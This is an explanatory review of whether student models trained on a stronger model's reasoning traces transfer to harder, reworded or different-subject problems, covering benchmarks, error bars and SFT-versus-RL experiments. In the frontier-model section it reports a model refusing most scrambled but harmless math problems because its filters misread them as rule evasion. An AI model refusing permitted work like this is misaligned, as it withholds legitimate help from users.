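# Whether training on a stronger model's reasoning traces generalises to new kinds of problems, and what varied data adds

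## What training on a teacher's reasoning traces is, and what counts as a new kind of problem

Reasoning distillation trains a language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers have a strong model, the teacher, solve a large set of problems at length, then train a second and usually smaller model, the student, to reproduce what the teacher wrote. The reasoning that the teacher writes before its final answer is called the reasoning trace, or in some papers a long chain of thought. Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train the student with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which an existing model learns to predict each token of a given response.

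Student models trained on a teacher's reasoning traces do well on exams similar to those their training problems came from. It is less clear whether they also improve on other kinds of problems, and whether more varied training data would help them do so. Both answers depend on what the training does and what counts as another kind of problem.

### From questions to a trained student

Training on a teacher's reasoning traces starts with a collection of questions. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the procedure, sorts question sources by who wrote the questions. People wrote some of them for contests or on online forums, and a language model wrote others from existing text, such as web pages, or with little or no source text.

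The teacher then answers every question, and the developers store its trace and final answer. They may discard traces that end in a wrong answer, which they identify by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the teacher's code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report from the Chinese company DeepSeek that made the method popular, describes sampling several responses to each question and keeping only the correct ones. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept traces with wrong answers because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than the solutions. Only 53.6% of their final set was correct according to their automatic grader. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers and found no significant gain from any.

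Last comes the training. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, give the quantity that it minimises, the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's response:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the teacher's response, the trace followed by the answer. $P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$ is the probability that the student, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. A token adds nothing to the sum if the student gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 1/2, and 4.6 if it is 1/100. The sum doesn't include the question's tokens.

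The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so training pushes the student to imitate wrong traces as strongly as correct ones. The student also only continues the teacher's text during training, whereas when tested it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes it has made.

Zhang and colleagues print a complete training example from the *s1* dataset. The question asks how many rational numbers between 0 and 1 have a numerator and denominator that, in lowest terms, multiply to 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The trace starts from the fact that the numerator and denominator share no prime factor, so all the factors of each of the eight primes below 20 must be in one or the other. That makes 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, half of which have the smaller number as the numerator, giving 128. The trace then applies the same argument to 12 in place of 20!. After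 the mistaken remark "Something is wrong here", a recount finds two fractions, 1/12 and 3/4, which matches the argument's result. Several more rounds of checking follow before the final answer, 128, and the student learns to predict all of this text, including the mistaken remark.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains on the model's own attempts instead of a teacher's. In *DeepSeek-R1*'s version, the model writes 16 responses to a question, and a program rewards those with a correct final answer and the required format. The update then makes responses that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two objectives. RL maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, while SFT has no reward term. If all 16 attempts fail in the same way, the model learns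 nothing from the question under RL, whereas SFT can still train it on a teacher's solution to a problem it cannot yet solve. The slogan in the paper's title sums up a common view of how the two methods differ in transfer, which later experiments test.

### Where the method came from

Training small models on the outputs of large ones is older than reasoning models. Doing so with long traces became common after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained largely by RL, along with six smaller students. *DeepSeek-R1* reports about 800,000 training examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the rest were tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. The mathematical examples averaged about 6,100 tokens. The students were Qwen and Llama models, two openly released families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and were trained by SFT alone. The 32-billion-parameter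 student solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by RL for more than 10,000 steps, and it solved 47.0%.

Two groups soon tested how little data was enough. Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,029 and took the traces from a Google Gemini model. Their student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning). Fine-tuning it took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%, or to 56.7% with a trick that makes the model think for longer. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 57.1% on AIME from 817 examples, picked from tens of millions of candidate problems.

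Others built bigger collections. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the datasets of this period typically paired mathematics or coding problems with one or more checked traces from R1. The OpenThoughts project grew its open dataset from 114,000 examples to a million and then to 1.2 million. At first it had about 89,000 mathematics questions, 20,000 on code, 4,000 on science and 1,000 puzzles. In DeepSeek's own data, mathematics and code made up three quarters of the examples and science little more than 1%. A student's performance outside mathematics and programming therefore depends heavily on transfer.

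### Harder, reworded, or in another subject

A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its questions differ from the training data in a stated way. Authors have to say what the difference is, because every new question differs from the old ones somehow. Studies of reasoning traces mostly use differences in difficulty, wording and subject.

If a student's training problems all resemble the one about 20!, a test can differ from them in difficulty, wording or subject. A harder test might be an olympiad problem that needs several such ideas in a row, with no hint as to which. A reworded test might ask how many ways there are to split 20! into two factors that share no prime, which removes the fractions but still has the answer 128. A test in another subject might ask which compound a given chemical reaction yields.

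None of the three has a clear boundary. Difficulty is usually defined relative to a particular model. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, and treated long traces as a further sign of a hard problem. Subjects overlap, since much of a physics exam is algebra. Hou and colleagues tested a wider range of problems, training on mathematics and testing on twelve other tasks, including science, action planning and multilingual reasoning.

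There is some evidence that students are sensitive even to changes in wording, which may seem the mildest of the three changes. Zhang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned student begins its response with unusual confidence when the question was in its training data, and they used this to build a detector. Given one question that a 32-billion-parameter student had seen and one it had not, the detector ranked them correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With paraphrased questions, the figure was 69%. Part of what the student retains therefore seems tied to the exact phrasing, though the experiment measured only confidence, not whether the answers got worse.

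No model could have trained on the AIME 2025 questions before the contest took place, but they match earlier editions in difficulty, style and subject. Muennighoff and colleagues had AIME problems from 1983 to 2021 in their question pool, so for a student like theirs, a new AIME exam is unseen but not OOD in any of the three senses.

All of this describes the test in relation to the fine-tuning data, which are a tiny part of the text the student was trained on. The student was first pretrained on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and few developers publish a full list of what that text contained. *DeepSeek-R1* gives unusual detail about the company's own starting model, whose pretraining text included a large amount of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. A chemistry question can be OOD for a set of mathematics traces and still resemble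 thousands of pages in the pretraining text, which may even include the question itself. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of a related training method, notes that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, and that these models fail on benchmarks released after their training ended.

Ye and colleagues hypothesise that the pretrained model already has the knowledge, and that a few hundred good traces work as templates for using it. If so, fine-tuning on mathematics might raise a chemistry score without teaching any chemistry, because the student now takes time to recall and check what it already knew. That would still be useful transfer, but it would depend on the base model, meaning the student before the training under study. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review, reports that even a random training signal can raise reasoning scores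 on Qwen models but not on Llama or OLMo models, and attributes the effect to pretraining. This is a reason for caution, because most of the work above uses Qwen models as students.

The practical remedy is to test the base model too, and to credit the traces only with the difference between its score and the trained model's. This does not show what pretraining covered, but it avoids crediting the dataset with ability the student already had.

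### Varied questions and varied solutions

"Diverse data" can mean two largely unrelated things. Question diversity is variety in the problems, including their number, source, topic and phrasing. Solution diversity is variety in the traces for the same problems. For the 20! question, a second trace might add solution diversity by using a different method, such as counting the fractions for 3!, 5! and 7!, which gives 2, 4 and 8, and inferring that each new prime doubles the number. Adding a geometry problem, or the same puzzle phrased as a forum request for help, increases question diversity.

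Suppose a developer can collect 16,000 traces. They could collect one for each of 16,000 questions, which gives more varied questions, or 16 for each of 1,000 questions, which gives more varied reasoning about each question. Studies that simply add data often change both kinds of variety, as well as the difficulty of the problems, so it is hard to tell what caused a gain.

Researchers have measured variety in both subject and solution method. Muennighoff and colleagues had a language model sort questions into subject domains, using the American Mathematical Society's classification. They then repeatedly picked a domain at random and drew a question from it, ending with 1,000 questions across 50 domains. Hou and colleagues had a model label the solution methods in each trace. They identified 138 distinct methods and found that datasets with more traces per question covered more of the rare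 ones. Both measures depend on the labelling model's judgement, and neither captures phrasing, so questions from 50 domains could still all be worded like textbook exercises.

### The benchmarks that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a small group of tests:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students, with 30 problems over two papers and whole numbers from 0 to 999 as answers.
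- HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is another contest for high-school students; studies here mostly use the February 2025 edition.
- MATH500 consists of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty from an older and larger collection.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming problems by date, so that testers can pick those from after a model's training.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the field scored 69.7%.
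- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, including law and history.
- IFEval checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required format.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) gathers very hard questions from specialists in many fields. Some studies use only its multiple-choice part.

A benchmark is held out if nobody consulted it while choosing the training recipe. Guha and colleagues held out AIME 2025, HMMT, the multiple-choice part of HLE and the newer LiveCodeBench problems until they had finished their experiments on the recipe. A held-out benchmark can still be contaminated, meaning that the training data contains test questions or near copies of them. Researchers usually check for this by searching for shared strings of words, which can miss a reworded copy.

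Scores also come in two forms. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of single attempts, and maj@k is the accuracy of the most common answer among k attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 by pass@1 and 83.3% by maj@64. Because the two can differ this much, comparing one model's pass@1 with another's maj@k doesn't show which model is better.

### How exact a score is

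Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool that the examiners could equally well have used. What matters is the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and the score only estimates it. If a model answers each of $n$ questions once and gets a share $p$ right, the standard error of the score, its typical distance from the accuracy on the pool, is

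$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 9 points for a model that scores 50% on 30 AIME questions, and about 1 point for a model that scores 13% on a test of 976 questions. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so the interval for the AIME score runs from about 32% to 68%.

The formula is unreliable for tests this short. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows by simulation that the usual intervals are too narrow on small benchmarks. The problem is clearest at extreme scores. A model that solves all 30 problems gets a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, would put its accuracy between 89% and 100%.

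Some of the error comes from chance in the model's responses, since it may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points between runs. Many papers therefore average over many attempts per question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this part prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from having drawn these questions and not others. Averaging over attempts reduces prediction noise but doesn't affect data noise. A thousand attempts at 30 problems will measure precisely how a model does on those 30, but if the set happens to contain a lot of geometry, the average will still reflect that.

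In Miller's example, the model's chances of solving each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and data noise makes up one third of the variance. For 30 questions, the standard error falls from 9.1 points with one attempt each to 6.5 with four and 5.6 with sixteen. Getting it below 5.3 requires more questions, however many attempts the model makes at each.

Most studies of training data try to establish which of two students is better. Both students usually take the same test, so comparing their answers question by question can give a more precise estimate of the gap with little extra work. Suppose one student solves 15 of 30 problems and another solves 18. If the second solved the same 15 and three more, the standard error of the 10-point gap is about 5.5 points. If their successes overlap only as much as chance would produce, it is about 13 points. A paper that reports only the two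 scores doesn't show which case applies, so readers have to assume the larger error. Even with the smaller error, the gap is below the usual threshold for significance of about two standard errors.

Wang reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant with one attempt per question and no pairing. Pairing and averaging together reduce that to between 2 and 4 points. These figures apply to models that are already trained. A second training run on the same data with another random seed would produce a slightly different student, and measuring that difference requires testing more than one run.

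## Tests of finished models on unseen exams and reworded problems

The quickest way to look for transfer is to give an already trained student model questions from outside its training data. Researchers have used new editions of exams, and existing problems with changed names, numbers or layout. These tests need no further training, so they take little compute and cover many models. The drawback is that the models differ in many ways besides their training on traces.

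### New exams

The most complete results are for OpenThinker3-7B, the student model of the OpenThoughts project. Guha and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model of the same family. The table gives percentage scores on the four benchmarks they held out, and on earlier editions of two of them, which they used to guide the training recipe.

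| Benchmark | Guided the recipe | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | yes | 15.0 | 69.0 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 | yes | 36.2 | 64.5 | 88.6 |
| AIME 2025 | no | 8.0 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | no | 2.0 | 42.7 | 47.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | no | 16.3 | 51.7 | 67.2 |
| HLE, multiple choice | no | 12.7 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

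On AIME 2025 the student scored 45 points above its starting model. The standard error of that difference is only about 10 points, even without pairing the two models' results by question, so chance in the selection of questions cannot explain the gain. Tuning the recipe to particular tests cannot explain much of it either. The gain was somewhat larger on AIME 2024 (54 points), which was used to tune the recipe, but on LiveCodeBench it was larger on the withheld problems (35 points) than on the others (28 points).

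All three large gains are on new questions of a familiar kind. The HMMT and newer LiveCodeBench problems, like those in AIME 2025, closely resemble earlier ones, and much of the student's training data came from contests or imitated contest problems. The scores make it unlikely that the student was recalling answers and show that it can apply what it learned to new problems, but they provide little evidence about subjects or formats outside its training.

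There is weak evidence of transfer to harder problems. HMMT seems harder than AIME 2025, since the teacher scored 15 points lower on it, yet the student closed 89% of the gap between its starting model and its teacher on HMMT, compared with 83% on AIME 2025 and 70% on the newer programming problems. The starting model scored 36.2% on the older LiveCodeBench problems and 16.3% on the newer ones. The newer problems may be more difficult, or some of the older ones may have been in the model's pretraining data.

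On the multiple-choice part of HLE, the student scored 10.2%, slightly below its starting model. The training may have failed to transfer beyond mathematics and code, but there are other possible explanations. Many HLE questions require specialist facts, and a 7-billion-parameter model that lacks a fact will not find it by reasoning for longer. The teacher also scored only 10.3%, so training on its traces may not help much with such questions.

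The scores are also close to what guessing could produce. On a question with eight options, for example, a guess is right 12.5% of the time. If both models are mostly guessing, the scores won't reflect better reasoning that still doesn't reach the answer. The drop may also be noise, since the standard error of such a difference would be about 2 points on a 500-question test. Long traces can lower scores too, because a model that reaches its token limit before answering gets no credit. Guha and colleagues saw this happen to Gemini 2.5 Pro on another benchmark.

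GPQA Diamond is a useful comparison, although it was used to guide the training recipe. It is also a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge, with four options per question. The starting model scored 24.6%, no better than guessing, while the student scored 53.7% and the teacher 65.0%. A model can therefore improve on a multiple-choice test even if it starts at the level of guessing. Supplying the relevant facts with each HLE question would help separate missing knowledge from weak reasoning.

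### The Alice in Wonderland test

An exam score is an average over different problems, so it doesn't show whether a model that solves a problem would still solve it with different numbers. The Alice in Wonderland test checks this with a puzzle far easier than any AIME question. *Alice in Wonderland* (June 2024) introduced the test and reported that basic reasoning broke down in the best models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

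The template begins "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters", and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. If Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, each brother has those 6 sisters plus Alice, so the answer is 7. With 4 brothers and 2 sisters, it is 3. The answer is always M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers. A model that solves the first version by this reasoning should do equally well on the second.

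In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Over 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was almost always right with one set of numbers and almost always wrong with another. To check whether some component skill was missing, the researchers kept the opening sentence and asked simpler questions, such as how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The large differences in accuracy between sets of numbers mostly disappeared, even on the question about girls, whose answer is also M + 1. The models could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably combine these steps when the question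 asked about Alice's brother.

To test reasoning models, the same group switched to versions of the puzzle that were less likely to be in training data. One of these, AIW Friends, replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and adds a sentence to remove an ambiguity. Its six variations all have the same solution structure. Guha and colleagues tested their own student models on them, with 100 samples per variation and up to 30,720 tokens per response. OpenThinker-32B, a larger student model from the same project, was right nearly every time on two variations and wrong nearly every time on another.

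With 100 samples, the standard error of each success rate is at most 5 points, so sampling error cannot produce such a swing. But the sampling settings may exaggerate it. Both groups used a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most probable next token almost every time. If a model would ordinarily write the right token 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%, at this temperature it writes the right one about 98% of the time. If those probabilities were reversed, it would write the right one only about 2% of the time. A modest shift in probability between two versions could therefore look like the difference between complete success and complete failure. Nezhurina and colleagues report that other settings left the main pattern unchanged, so temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

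Average scores on AIW Friends bear little relation to contest scores, as these percentages from Nezhurina and colleagues show:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | SFT on traces | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RL | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SFT on traces | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT on traces | 41.7 | 15.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT on traces | 55.5 | 10.7 |
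| OpenThinker3-7B | SFT on traces | 69.0 | 7.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on traces | 72.6 | 0.3 |

The top and bottom rows are Qwen students of the same size, both trained on DeepSeek's traces. The top one, a later version of the *s1* student, trained on about a thousand traces, and the bottom one trained on about 800,000 examples. The difference between them therefore can't be explained just by whether a model trained on traces, or by more traces helping. A score of 0.3% over six variations also looks more like the same mistake made every time, such as forgetting to add the extra person, than like sensitivity to numbers.

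Reasoning models still did better on average than conventional ones. Across AIW Friends and two longer puzzles, most of the reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are much larger but do not write long traces, scored below 20%. Since the training traces were unrelated to the Alice puzzles, this suggests useful but uneven transfer.

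A model can score well on one puzzle template and still do poorly on a closely related puzzle. In a small experiment, Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle, mixed with general instruction data and without long reasoning traces. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most variations, and it also handled versions in which Bob replaced Alice. It still did poorly on a closely related puzzle that features both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared after the original puzzle became public, showed the same pattern. The group suspects that the puzzle had leaked into Claude's training data.

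The test's main weakness is its narrowness, which Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. A few related templates can show that a model is unreliable on some problems, but not how often it would fail on reworded problems in general.

### Disguised and rewritten contest problems

Several studies from 2026 apply the same idea to more problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 text changes to every problem in AIME 2024 and 2025. A program makes each change and can reverse it exactly, so the mathematics stays the same. Three of the changes affect the words: one adds "not not" before numbers and adjectives, and the others replace terms with their opposites or with arbitrary labels, which the prompt defines. Three more interleave the problem with a second one, by line, word or character. Another three reverse the order of the sentences, the words or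 the letters within each word. The last four lay the text out on a grid, for instance in a zigzag or around the edge of a rectangle.

The prompt describes each change and tells the model to restore the problem before solving it, except for double negatives, which need no explanation. The researchers sampled five open-weight models 16 times per problem and three commercial models 8 times. The open models include students trained on reasoning traces. The accuracy of one such student, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, fell by an average of 53%. The accuracy of another, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student, fell to zero on the hardest changes, such as character-by-character interleaving.

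These figures overstate the effect of ordinary rewording. All eight models handled the changed words relatively well, and the open models lost most on reversals and grids. Restoring a grid means working on single characters, which is awkward for a model that reads text in chunks of several letters, and it can use many tokens. On the rectangle layout, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right. Any response that reaches 32,000 tokens counts as a failure on the benchmark, so a student can fail before it gets to the mathematics.

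To remove the decoding step, Golikov and colleagues also gave the models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy still fell for all the open models, so part of their fragility seems to come from working after a long stretch of their own earlier text.

Changes closer to ordinary editing come from a competition that Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describe. Entrants have to predict whether a model's correct answer to an olympiad problem will survive changes to the problem. Mathematicians turn each problem into a template with a short program that computes the answer. In one geometry problem, for example, the three sides of a triangle become variables. There are seven families of changes:

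- rephrasing the problem;
- renaming its variables or characters;
- moving it to a different setting, or "domain";
- adding irrelevant information;
- adding typing errors;
- making expert edits that keep the answer but exploit conventions or unstated assumptions;
- making the problem unsolvable, so that the right response is to report that it has no solution.

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break*, who entered the competition, set out how its labels work. The labels apply only when a model always solves the original, so that its accuracy $a_0$ is 1. If $a_\phi$ is its accuracy on family $\phi$, the number that matters is the largest drop,

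$$\Delta = \max_\phi\,(a_0 - a_\phi)$$

The model's answer is "robust" if $\Delta$ is at most 0.10, "spurious" if it is at least 0.25, and unlabelled in between. Suppose a model solves 95% of the rephrased versions and 90% of those with typing errors, but only 70% of those in a new setting. The largest drop is 0.30, so the answer counts as spurious despite the smaller drops on the other changes.

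Because the label depends on the largest drop, it is sensitive to chance. If a model's true success rate is 90% under each of six families, and it makes ten attempts at each, at least one family will show a drop of 0.25 or more about 35% of the time. "Spurious" is also a strong word for what the rule measures, since a model may have reasoned soundly about the original problem and still be unreliable on one altered version.

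DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a student trained on traces from an updated R1, did badly by this measure. For problems it had solved from MATH, an older collection of competition problems, a change of setting cut its accuracy by at least 0.25 in 86% of cases. Taken at face value, this means the student's skill depends heavily on how a problem is presented.

The 86% may reflect the rewriting procedure as well as the student. In a sample of olympiad problems, surface changes, such as rephrasing and new settings, decided the label in 10% of cases or fewer. That sample had only seven usable problems, but the gap between the two figures is very wide. If rewriting accidentally changed the answers to some MATH problems, the student would lose marks for solving them correctly. Ishraq and colleagues also tried to reproduce the organisers' MATH labels by generating their own, and the two sets agreed slightly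 less often than expected by chance.

On the olympiad problems, the most common reason for a "spurious" label was an added premise that contradicted the rest. Handling such a premise differs from coping with new wording because the right response changes. In a separate test on unsolvable versions of American contest problems, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 samples, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. A small Qwen model more often kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens (79% of its samples).

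Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made much milder changes to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They built 677 pairs of original and altered problems, changing the characters' names in 341 and the format of numbers in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model got the original right and the altered version wrong. The three models they tested flipped on 28.8% to 45.1% of pairs, and all three flipped more often when the number format changed than when the names did.

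None of the three models had been trained on a teacher's long traces, but one was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the starting point for OpenThinker3-7B. Its answers flipped from right to wrong on 18.2% of the pairs with new names and 39.6% of those with new number formats. Much of the fragility of student models may therefore predate their training on traces. The flip rate also exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because it ignores answers that change from wrong to right.

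### How frontier models do

On the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Language models can therefore solve disguised problems, although some disguises remain difficult. Gemini solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Claude 4.6 Opus's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Newer models have since replaced all three.

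Strong models still fail on some altered problems. Štefánik and colleagues report that rephrasing one olympiad problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and that adding typing errors to another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. They chose these cases to show that their templates can mislead strong models, so the cases don't indicate how common such failures are. Every percentage they list is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten attempts at each version. If so, the fall from 60% to 30% is a difference of three correct answers and could easily be chance.

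In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six common multiple-choice benchmarks, grouped the changes by type and recorded the largest drop in score within each group. Paraphrasing lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, between 0.5 and 1.2 for the Qwen3 models, and 5.7 for GPT-5. Typing errors and altered spacing lowered every model's score by more, between 6 and 10 points.

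The small losses from paraphrasing are reassuring, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer or more uniform. The models also had to answer with an option letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

### Whether training on traces is the cause

Students trained on traces are often fragile, but the traces may not be the cause. On AIW Friends, models that had also gone through RL, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, fluctuated as much as those trained only to imitate a teacher. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much steadier, but OpenAI has not published their training data, and Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that it contained similar puzzles.

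The competition labels suggest the same. Ishraq and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student with three small reasoning models from other developers. In all 20 cases where two of the four models had a label for the same problem, the labels matched. In this sample, whether an answer survived depended on the problem and hardly at all on how the model had learned to reason. But the sample is small, and much of the agreement may come from contradictory premises that mislead every model.

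Isolating the effect of the traces requires giving the same reworded problems to a student and its starting model. If both fail on the same versions, the weakness came from the starting model. If only the student fails, training on traces probably caused it, and if the student fails on fewer versions, the training helped. The published AIW Friends scores include 7.0% for OpenThinker3-7B but no score for its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Han and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but not OpenThinker3-7B. Also testing a version of the starting model trained by RL on the same questions would show whether imitation does more harm or good than learning from reward.

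*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) uses this paired design to study pronouns. It tests six of DeepSeek's students, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult English datasets and compares each with the original model it was fine-tuned from. The students were better at working out pronouns, and because each was compared with its own original, the improvement can be credited to DeepSeek's fine-tuning. However, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were not reasoning problems, so the reasoning traces were not the only change.

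## Experiments that train on mathematics and test on other subjects

DeepSeek trained its student models on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and general tasks, so their gains don't show whether skill in one subject carries over to another. To find out, researchers train a model on one subject alone and test it on the others.

Two groups have trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. One concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces transfers poorly and reinforcement learning (RL) transfers well. The other trained on traces for longer and found that SFT transfers broadly.

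### SFT and RL on the same mathematics problems

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, took 47,000 mathematics problems of varying difficulty from two existing collections. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote traces for them, and the researchers kept only the traces that reached the right answer. They used SFT to train one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on these traces for 1.5 passes through the data. They trained another copy on the same problems with RL, rewarding correct answers without using the traces. The RL run took 140 steps, about as many as SFT.

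The researchers then tested both models on three groups of four benchmarks. The mathematics group was AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and a set of olympiad problems. "Other reasoning" covered GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench (multiple-choice questions about planning) and HeadQA (exam questions for healthcare specialists). "Non-reasoning" covered IFEval, CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), HaluEval (spotting invented information) and MC-TACO (common sense about time). The average scores, in percent, were:

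| Benchmarks | Qwen3-14B-Base | After SFT on traces | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues calculate each model's proportional gain on a group of benchmarks and divide it by the gain on mathematics:

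$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b=1}^{n_g} \left(\frac{s_b}{s_{b,0}} - 1\right), \qquad TI_g = 100 \times \frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of benchmarks in group $g$, $s_{b,0}$ is the starting model's score on benchmark $b$, $s_b$ is the trained model's score, and $G_g$ is the average proportional gain. A Transferability Index ($TI$) of 100 means the model's proportional gain on the group was as large as its gain on mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse on the group. On the non-reasoning group, the index was −41 for SFT and +29 for RL.

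For other reasoning, the paper reports an index of 68.6 for SFT and 79.6 for RL, but applying its formula to its scores gives about 86 and 84. By the recalculated figures, SFT transferred to other kinds of reasoning about as well as RL did. However, both figures depend almost entirely on ACPBench, where the starting model scored only 10.7% and the SFT student scored 68.6%, a proportional gain of 541%. Without ACPBench, the index falls to about zero for SFT and 15 for RL.

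The separate scores are easier to interpret. The GPQA Diamond score rose from 42.6% to 55.9% with SFT and to 57.7% with RL, so the two methods did nearly equally well there. The LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.7% to 21.9% with SFT but rose to 40.6% with RL. The evidence against SFT therefore comes mainly from programming and the non-reasoning tests.

Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that mostly came from other developers. All nine SFT models in their table had a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. However, eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index on other reasoning tasks. The comparison is uneven because seven of the SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which had more instruction-following ability to lose, while all six RL models started from pretrained ones.

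More varied questions did not solve the problem. The group also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on traces for 232,000 questions in subjects including mathematics, chemistry and business. This student's index on non-reasoning tasks was −57, and its score on GPQA Diamond was 43.9%, barely above the starting model's.

### Forgetting or a change of format

Huan and colleagues attribute the losses to SFT moving the model too far from where it started. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after training, which is zero when the two are identical. On IFEval prompts, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for a second SFT student, trained on answers the teacher wrote with its thinking mode off.

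In one example of such a change, they asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The RL model repeated the request and wrote an email. The SFT student began "Okay, so I need to write an email", discussed the instructions for thousands of tokens and never produced the email.

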